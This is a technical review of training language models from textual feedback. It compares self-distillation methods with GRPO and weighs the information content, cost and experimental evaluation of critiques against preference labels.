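In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They trained each model four times, for 200 steps. The table shows the change in accuracy on the test problems, in points. The last two columns compare the direction of each method's update at the start of training with the direction that would raise the reward on the test problems. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

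| Model | GRPO, change | SDPO, change | GRPO, direction | SDPO, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +0.42 | +0.06 |

Each half has only about 65 problems, so the drops for the two Qwen models amount to less than two problems and could be noise. The drop for Olmo is much larger, and GRPO improved all three models using the same training problems.

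Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's original advantage over GRPO. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead on the training problems, and most of its gain carried over to tests the model had not trained on. But with both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps.

They found a similar pattern in the science and tool-use tasks. Models trained with SDPO and GRPO were about equally accurate on new questions from their training subject, averaging 66.1% and 67.0% across the five subjects. Training with SDPO on any one of the four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

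Comparing update directions tests an assumption behind the method. A teacher that matched the posterior in Korbak and colleagues' account of RLHF, with the current policy as the prior, would move the student in exactly the direction that raises expected reward. The weak match suggests that the model with feedback in its prompt is not such a teacher. But for Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty is larger than the difference between the methods. The comparison also covers only the first step of training. In the same study, a related method improved some scores considerably even though its first updates pointed away from higher reward.

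*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that even a teacher with a higher average reward than the student can make the student worse. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the teacher has read one of them:

| | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution that the teacher read | 0.30 | 0.69 | +0.83 |
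| Another correct solution | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The teacher is right 70% of the time and the student 60%, but SDPO penalises the other correct solution so heavily that a small step towards the teacher makes the student less likely to be right. The paper instead proposes a forward cross-entropy loss, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights. In this example, a small step on that loss makes the student more likely to be right.

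### Confidence that the student cannot justify

A model that has seen the answer expresses less uncertainty as it reasons. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems, counting ten expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "maybe". Without a solution in its prompt, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used these expressions 182.5 times on average. With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used them 8.8 times.

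Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. The model solved 54.8% of AIME 2024 problems before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution in view. Refine-then-imitate training has the same risk, because a correct revision can still teach the policy to skip the checks it needs when it has no help.

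SDPO had a similar effect. When the same model trained on 14,000 mathematics problems, with the teacher given full solutions, its accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC23. GRPO slightly improved accuracy on both. Removing the model's long private reasoning from the solutions made SDPO's drop in accuracy smaller.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing hesitation caused the decline by running GRPO with a penalty on the same ten words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but penalizing such common words could also harm the model's reasoning in other ways.

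Their explanation also helps account for the good results in coding and science. Confidence does little harm when a model keeps meeting the same kinds of problem. LiveCodeBench has only 131 problems, and the chemistry questions fall into six types. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems, SDPO learned sets of up to 128 quickly and shortened the answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO. On other mathematics tests, the model did worse after SDPO than before, even when trained on the full set.

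Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that write long reasoning before they answer. They gave the teacher a full worked solution to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy across three competition tests fell for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest loss was 17% of the original score.

They ran a useful control with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

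| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when it had not seen the solution, so learning token by token from a teacher is not harmful in itself. Short training drafts alone don't explain the harm either. The drafts stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed nearly 39,000, which might have taught the models to reason less, but the student improved with equally short drafts when the teacher had not seen the solution.

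The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution. Kaur and colleagues also found that self-distillation helped ordinary instruction-tuned models more reliably, but the two they tested on arithmetic puzzles each gained only 0.6 points.

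### Whether the teacher's scores locate the mistake

SDPO assumes that reading the feedback changes the model's probabilities where the draft goes wrong. The mistake in the summing function is easy to see, but a long mathematical argument may contain one bad step among hundreds of sentences. The teacher has to detect that step while computing the next token, without writing down any reasoning.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, checked this on wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. A language model marked the faulty sentences, and two models had to confirm each one. For the Olmo models' answers, one of those two had also marked the sentences, so only the other was independent. The researchers then compared how much the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first mistake with how much they changed after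 sound sentences in the same answer, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the latter. They subtracted the effect of unrelated text of the same kind.

The table shows results for mathematics problems of medium difficulty. A useful teacher should have a positive "location" number, meaning that its probabilities change more at the mistake, and a negative "correction" number, meaning that the student's wording there becomes less likely.

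| What the teacher read | Qwen3-1.7B, location | Qwen3-1.7B, correction | Olmo-3-32B, location | Olmo-3-32B, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| Critique by the same model | +0.25 | −0.14 | +0.54 | −0.39 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.99 | −0.90 | +0.96 | −0.50 |

Showing the teacher a correct solution barely helped it find the mistake. Even averaged over a whole answer, the teacher's signal did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones to the same problem. Critiques worked much better. The models that wrote them had seen the same correct solution, but one of them, GPT-5.2, is far stronger than the two teachers, so the fairest comparison is with the critiques that each teacher wrote for itself. Those helped the small model modestly and the large model clearly.

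Maniparambil and colleagues asked for critiques that quote a faulty sentence and explain what is wrong with it, and they tested the two parts separately. The quotation mostly determined where the teacher's probabilities changed, but the explanation was needed to make the mistake less probable. When given the critique, the teacher also assigned higher probability to words like "wait" and "but" just after the mistake. Critiques may therefore preserve the expressions of hesitation that are suppressed when the teacher sees a full solution instead.

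They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on larger puzzles. GRPO reached 50.9%. Adding a training signal from GPT-5 mini's critiques raised this by 5.5 points, and a signal from correct solutions raised it by 5.8. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a teacher's scores reveal almost nothing about the mistake when the teacher has read only a solution. Combining the two signals helped more than either alone, reaching 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques. Writing them took only 6% of the training time. The experiment was small, and every critic had access to the correct solution.

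Two other studies suggest that teachers often make little use of what they read. Adhinarta and colleagues examined On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a method close to SDPO that gives the teacher a reference solution. In the original version, the teacher also reasons at length before answering, while the student answers directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a teacher that received the right solution, a solution to a different problem or no solution. When the trained models could reason at length, they averaged 65.0%, 65.1% and 65.3% respectively across three mathematics tests, compared with 63.1% before training, so the reference solution made no visible difference. In tests without long reasoning, most of the gain came from imitating the teacher's reasoning style.

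In November 2026, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, gave the teacher correct or incorrect solutions written by a stronger model. On text problems, either kind raised the student's accuracy by 1.95 points. On problems with images, correct solutions raised it by 3.69 points and incorrect ones by 2.98. Direct imitation was more sensitive to errors on the image problems, where its gain fell from 2.06 points with correct solutions to 0.93 with incorrect ones.

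Radevski and colleagues regard this as a strength, since developers would not have to check the solutions. They also found that the content mattered. On the image problems, a solution to a different problem produced a much weaker signal that pointed in a different direction. The incorrect solutions were probably near misses, because the stronger model had also solved each of these problems correctly. These solutions shared most of their reasoning with correct ones and differed mainly near the end, and 69% of the student's drafts hit the length limit before stating an answer.

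Most of a critique concerns the mistake, unlike a nearly correct solution, so the results with incorrect solutions don't show that an incorrect critique would be harmless. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, study how closely feedback should match the student's attempt. Their company, Gensyn, recommends feedback that repeats the correct steps almost word for word and changes only what it must, so that the training signal concerns the reasoning and not the style. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also has a teacher write a critique of each wrong attempt, but removes the critique before training so that the student learns only from text it wrote itself.

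Textual feedback doesn't always help, even when it comes from running the program. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) applied SDPO to five tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. After training with execution feedback, a 120-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs that beat the reference speed 26.3% of the time, compared with 30.4% after training without it. The score was lower with feedback in all three runs, but results varied too much between runs to show that feedback did harm, only that it didn't help. Barnes suggests that feedback may add little when a program's speed already provides a detailed score, or when a large model can already identify the errors.

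### The case for the method

Many of these criticisms concern teachers that read complete solutions. SDPO was also meant for problems that the model cannot yet solve, where it learns nothing from GRPO because none of its attempts are correct. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training on one very hard programming problem at a time, using its error messages. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or an ordinary conversation with feedback. The model didn't need to generalise, because it only had to solve the problem it was training on. This experiment shows what textual feedback can add more clearly than the science results do, but it doesn't counter the results of the coding test on new problems, where the teacher could also read error messages.

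Their own tests showed little forgetting. After the coding experiment, the average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues found much larger losses, but they trained on science questions and for more steps, so both results could be right.

Shorter reasoning can also be an improvement. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times, wrote that it was "going in circles" and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues agree that some hesitation is redundant, but SDPO removes hesitation whether or not the model will need it on a new problem.

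Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the reward. Combining them with GRPO's advantages helped a small model considerably but slightly reduced the accuracy of stronger ones. The combination might still generalise better, but their coding evaluation could not show this. Adhinarta and colleagues tested self-distillation without a reward term like GRPO's, and did not cover several newer variants.

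### Textual feedback in a released model

The software company Cursor has used a more limited version of the idea in a product. Its coding model Composer 2.5, released by May 2026, works through tasks that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model once tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company trained the model on such local mistakes:

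1. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools.
2. The model with the hint in view becomes the teacher. Its probability for the missing tool falls, and its probability for a valid one rises.
3. A KL loss moves the student towards these probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole task.

TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies this method as self-distillation. It avoids some of the problems researchers found with SDPO, because the hint reveals one local correction instead of a full solution and the teacher doesn't have to search for the mistake, which Cursor has already located. Besides errors, Cursor used the method for coding style and for how the model communicates, where a person can often say what is wrong but no test can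 check it. The announcement doesn't compare Composer 2.5 with a version trained without hints, so it is unclear how much the hints contributed.

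## How much a critique teaches compared with a preference label

Anyone with a limited budget for human feedback has to decide what to ask people for. The usual argument for critiques is that a model needs fewer of them than preference labels to become equally good. Suppose that reaching quality $q$ takes $n_c(q)$ critiques or $n_p(q)$ labels. The claim is then that

$$\frac{n_p(q)}{n_c(q)} > 1.$$

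If 1,000 critiques improve a model as much as 4,000 preference labels, one critique is worth four labels. This ratio may change with the task, the training method and the quality the model has already reached. Critiques take longer to produce than labels, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself make them cheaper for the same improvement. If a critique costs $k_c$ and a label costs $k_p$, critiques are cheaper only when the ratio exceeds $k_c / k_p$.

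Chen and colleagues call ILF remarkably sample-efficient, but their code experiments compared critiques with demonstrations and did not include preference labels.

### Bits in a label and bits in a critique

A preference label picks one of two outputs, so it carries at most one bit, as much as the result of a coin toss. It carries less when annotators make mistakes. If either output is equally likely to be better and the annotator is right with probability $a$, the label carries

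$$1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a) \log_2 (1-a)$$

bits. In a small check, Scheurer and colleagues agreed with their annotators' choices 81% of the time. If the researchers were always right, each label carried about 0.3 bits, and all 5,000 labels together carried about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes.

The critiques in the same study averaged 20.4 tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a critique could in principle hold 318 bits, about a thousand times as much as a label. A real critique teaches a model less than this, because most sequences of tokens are not English and much of the variation among real critiques is only in wording. For example, "leaves out the breakup" and "doesn't mention that they split up" teach a model the same thing in different words.

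The useful part of a critique can be small. Of the critiques, 77% were mainly about missing content, 16% about accuracy, 5% about coherence and 2% about something else. By a rough calculation, knowing which of these four kinds of problem a summary has provides 1.04 bits on average, about the same as one perfectly reliable preference label. The critique also identifies the missing detail, but that detail belongs to one Reddit post. For other posts, the policy has to learn something more general, such as to include the reason for a quarrel.

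In ILF, the critique can influence the policy only through a revision. Some of its information is lost because many revisions did not fix the flaw the critic named. The refiner also adds its own knowledge, so the policy can learn things from a revision that were not in the critique. The number of bits in the critique is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the revision teaches.

Tayal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when verbal feedback improves sample efficiency. They suggest studying the question with rate–distortion theory, which describes how much accuracy a message must lose to fit into fewer bits. Here the loss would be the drop in the trained policy's quality when labels replace critiques. That drop might be small for a complaint like "too long", since a few comparisons between long and short answers could teach the same lesson, but it would probably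 be larger for a specific instruction like "slice with a step of two".

### What the theory proves

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback on it. Each action also earns a reward, which the agent never sees. The agent considers a set of hypotheses about the problem, each of which determines both the rewards and the feedback, and discards any that the feedback contradicts.

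In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and an agent has to guess the result. If it guesses heads and the feedback is "miss", all three probabilities remain possible. If the feedback adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the agent can also discard 0.5, even though the reward is the same.

The results depend on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the agent's set, and the agent can work out the rewards that follow from any hypothesis.
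- The agent can check how well a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis.
- On average, no hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one does.

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the reward of each action is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. A small dimension means that each piece of feedback removes a lot of uncertainty about rewards.

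For a solution with several steps, the dimension grows exponentially with the number of steps if the feedback is only a verdict, but in proportion to the number of steps if a critique locates or corrects the first mistake. The number of attempts grows in the same way in Zhang and colleagues' argument for Critique-GRPO. If the feedback gives the whole solution, the dimension does not depend on the number of steps, so in this analysis a demonstration is more informative than any critique. Critiques would need some other advantage over demonstrations, such as lower cost or targets that are easier to learn.

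A more general result covers feedback that distinguishes between good and bad actions at least as well as the reward does. By this measure, learning from such feedback is never harder than learning from the reward. Xu and colleagues also present an algorithm, HELiX, and limit how much reward it can lose compared with always choosing the best action. Over $T$ attempts, the total loss grows no faster than about

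$$T^{3/4} \sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension, leaving out a term for the number of distinct hypotheses and some logarithmic factors. The limit on the average loss per attempt therefore halves each time the number of attempts grows 16-fold. For standard algorithms that see the reward, a fourfold increase is enough. The advantage of informative feedback appears in $d$, which can be exponentially smaller.

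That comparison is with rewards, though, and a preference label can carry much more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. In the earlier example of five steps with ten candidates each, suppose the annotator prefers whichever solution gets further before its first mistake, or declares a tie. The learner can try the ten candidates for the first step in five pairs, and only the pair with the right candidate will have a winner. Repeating this for every step takes at most 25 comparisons, or 50 attempts, while verdicts on whole solutions may require 100,000 attempts. The learner also needs about 50 attempts with a critic who only points out the first mistake, so in this example such critiques have no advantage over preference labels. If the critic also supplies each correction, the learner needs only about five attempts.

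The theory also leaves out the main difficulty of training, which is carrying a lesson over to new prompts. HELiX works on one problem and keeps the feedback in its context. Xu and colleagues tested it on Battleship and Minesweeper and compared it with a simpler way of prompting the same model. HELiX earned more reward, but both agents learned from verbal feedback, so the comparison does not measure how much words add to a score. The dimension is also an unreliable guide to difficulty, because it can be infinite for an easy problem, for example when the feedback names the best action and reveals nothing about the others.

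### Two measured exchange rates

Two studies have estimated how many comparisons a piece of text can replace, though neither trained a language model to write better answers. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback in Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a system when only a few trials are possible. One task is to choose a car's dimensions to balance weight against safety. After each batch of trials, the decision maker answers questions in free text. A language model uses all the answers so far to label the better result in many pairs, and a statistical model learns from these labels which settings to try next. One message could be more useful than 8 to 16 direct comparisons.

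The advantage makes sense because a message about someone's goals can apply to every pair of results. Knowing that safety matters more than weight settles hundreds of comparisons, including new ones. Most critiques of a summary are less general. The tasks were also small, with five to eight adjustable settings, and used predefined formulas in place of the decision maker's preferences. For language models, the finding supports asking annotators to state the general rule behind a complaint.

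The other estimate is higher. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs. They started with 5,000 human preference labels and had language models write a critique of every answer. The reward model read each answer together with its critique. The table shows its average accuracy at picking the better answer in the four categories of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

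| Model used to build the reward model | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, base version | 56.5% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already fine-tuned | 69.5% | 61.2% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped the two base models a lot, but they added only 0.9 points to the already fine-tuned model. Ye and colleagues tried five other critics with that model, and all five lowered its average. So one critique doesn't always help as much as 40 preference labels.

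The figure also measures more than what the reward model learned. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, critiqued the test answers too, so the reward model had those critiques as input when it chose between answers. A fairer test of learning would withhold critiques during testing, as the tests of first-attempt accuracy do. Every critique also accompanied a human preference label, so these experiments show what critiques add to labels but can't show whether critiques could replace them.

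### The summarisation test

Scheurer and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their annotators gave both kinds of feedback on the same Reddit posts. The researchers used the critiques for ILF and the labels to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which chose the best of 64 summaries at test time. The table gives the results with 5,000 training posts, all from one evaluation, with standard errors of 1.8 to 1.9 points.

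| Method | Human feedback | Summaries drawn per test post | Wins against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | 5,000 critiques | 1 | 36.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model, best of 64 | 5,000 labels | 64 | 45.1% |
| ILF model, best of 64 | 5,000 critiques and 5,000 labels | 64 | 50.8% |

The method that used preference labels beat ILF by 9 points, and it was also ahead with 100 and with 1,000 posts. The two methods differed in several ways besides the type of feedback, so these results don't necessarily contradict the claim that critiques are more sample-efficient.

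The reward model chose among summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, while ILF fine-tuned the original GPT-3. This difference in starting models matters most when there is little feedback. With 100 labels, the reward model picked the better of two summaries 53.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even without any selection, the instruction-tuned model did better than ILF with 100 critiques, so the reward model's lead at this size probably comes more from the better starting model than from the labels.

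The reward model became useful with more labels, as its accuracy rose to 67.2% with 1,000 and 73.4% with 5,000. But it selected from 64 summaries per post, while ILF generated only one. Generating the extra summaries takes more computing time on every request. ILF generated 25,000 revisions once, before training. Drawing 63 extra summaries per post exceeds that number after about 400 posts, not counting the computation for scoring and fine-tuning. A user who can wait for 64 summaries might prefer the reward model, and a company that answers millions of requests might prefer ILF, regardless of the value of a single critique.

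Scheurer and colleagues infer from the third row that critiques and labels teach a model different things, so their benefits add up. The combination was 5.7 points better than using the reward model with the instruction-tuned model, or about two standard errors. But it used twice as many annotations, and the best of a better set of candidates will usually be better. Fine-tuning on human summaries worked about as well as ILF on its own, and adding the reward model to that version might have matched the combination without critiques, but the researchers did not try it.

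The value of a label also depends heavily on where it came from. Scheurer and colleagues' reward model reached 68.6% accuracy on their own data when they trained it on 90,000 labels from an earlier study of Reddit summaries, and 73.4% when they trained it on 5,000 labels of their own. On the earlier study's test data, the model trained on the 90,000 labels did better, with 69.3% against 61.9%. A critique therefore is not worth any fixed number of labels.

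### Time and money

A comparison with equal numbers of annotations also favours critiques, because they take longer to write. The table shows average times per item.

| Material | What the annotator produces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Preference label | 61.5 seconds |
| Reddit summaries | Critique | 182.5 seconds |
| Reddit summaries | Ideal summary | 195.5 seconds |
| Pairs of long answers | Ranking | 419 seconds |
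| Pairs of long answers | Ranking, marked passages and reasons | 455 seconds |
| Faulty Python programs | Critique and repaired program | 27 minutes |

For summaries, writing a critique took three times as long as giving a preference label. At that rate, 5,000 critiques take about 253 hours, enough time for roughly 14,800 labels. If Scheurer and colleagues had allotted the same hours to each, the reward model would have had nearly three times as much data, and ILF would have been further behind. Writing a critique was also only 7% quicker than writing an ideal summary, which is not surprising because summaries were limited to 48 tokens.

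The ratio is very different for long answers. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages and giving reasons added only 9% to the annotators' time. They spent most of their effort carefully reading the question, the source document and both answers, and by then they already knew what was wrong. They gave their reasons by ticking boxes, and writing full sentences would have taken longer. Still, a critique can take little extra time when people are already reading the text closely.

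*Memento No More* (2025) reports a similar amount of work for coaching AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An expert needed about 19 minutes for each finished hint. Finding the mistake in a failed attempt took 5 minutes and writing the hint took 2. Most of the rest went into checking that the hint applied to the right cases and corrected them. The 24 hints for a set of office tasks took 7.6 hours. Each hint addressed a type of mistake, so the system could use it many times.

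The published prices are less informative than the times because neither is for a critique alone. Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each code example, or about $51 an hour, but this covered a repair as well as a critique. The slowest tenth of the examples took at least 43 minutes, and the quickest tenth took 4 minutes or less. The summarisation study's $40,000 works out at $8 per training post, but it covered the label, the critique, the ideal summary and the human evaluations. Unit tests can also label programs as right or wrong for free, so critiques of code have to be weighed against free labels.

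Quality control adds to the cost of collecting critiques. For *HelpSteer3*, a public collection of feedback on chatbot answers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Each critique was supposed to have 50 to 250 words. Three to five people worked on each task, and the researchers kept only the three whose overall judgements agreed most, because they had noticed that an annotator who disagreed with everyone else tended to be mistaken. Other people then edited the answers, but early on they often followed their own opinions instead of the critiques, and some tasks had to be redone. Preference labels also need repeated judgements, but they involve no edits to check.

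### Designing a fair test

None of the experiments so far isolates the value of a critique. Song and colleagues compared critiques with verdicts on single answers rather than preferences between answers. Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF in one study, but it didn't use any written critiques. CH-Wang and colleagues came closest, with the same annotators and prompts and almost the same hours, but they did not compare the results with revisions written without feedback.

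A fair test would start with one model and have it write all the drafts. Researchers would assign prompts at random to annotators who either choose between two drafts or critique one. Each annotator should do only one of these jobs for a given prompt, so that the recorded time includes reading the prompt. Annotators in the ILF code experiment chose drafts that looked easy to fix. A fair test should not allow this, because it makes critiques look more useful than they would be on ordinary mistakes.

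The people who choose between drafts should have the same information as the people who write critiques, including any test results, reference answers or means of looking up facts. The policy should write its own revisions, because a stronger refiner can pass on its own abilities, and the experiment then measures those as well as the critiques. If the policy produces too few good revisions, a stronger model can revise the drafts, but it should then also write candidates for the people choosing between drafts to compare.

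Training could use DPO for every group, so that only the source of the pairs differs:

| Group | Better output | Worse output |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Draft that the annotator preferred | The other draft |
| Critiques | Revision written with the critique | Draft |
| No feedback | Revision written without a critique | Draft |
| Wrong feedback | Revision written with a critique of another draft | Draft |

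The difference between the second and third groups shows what the critiques contribute beyond a second attempt. All the groups should generate the same number of outputs during training, so the first group may need extra drafts to match the revisions. At test time, each model should write one answer per prompt. Researchers who include best-of-64 sampling should give every group 64 attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

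A single comparison cannot match the number of annotations, the hours and the money all at once. Researchers can instead train each group on several amounts of feedback, say 250, 1,000 and 4,000 annotations, and plot quality against each of the three measures. The horizontal distance between two curves then shows how much of one kind of feedback is needed to match the other at any level of quality. For short summaries, a critique would have to be worth at least three labels to justify the time it takes, but for long answers a little more than one might be enough.

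People should judge the results, since model judges often miss the flaws that critiques identify. The evaluation would also need many more comparisons than most of these studies have used. Researchers need about 800 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of them, and about 2,200 if it wins 53%.

The best use of an annotation budget may also be to mix types of feedback. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out how to spend a fixed budget when exact labels, preferences and a model's own guesses are all available. It does not consider critiques, but the same approach could include them. For example, annotators could give most pairs a quick preference label and write a critique only when both answers share a fault, which comparing them would not reveal.
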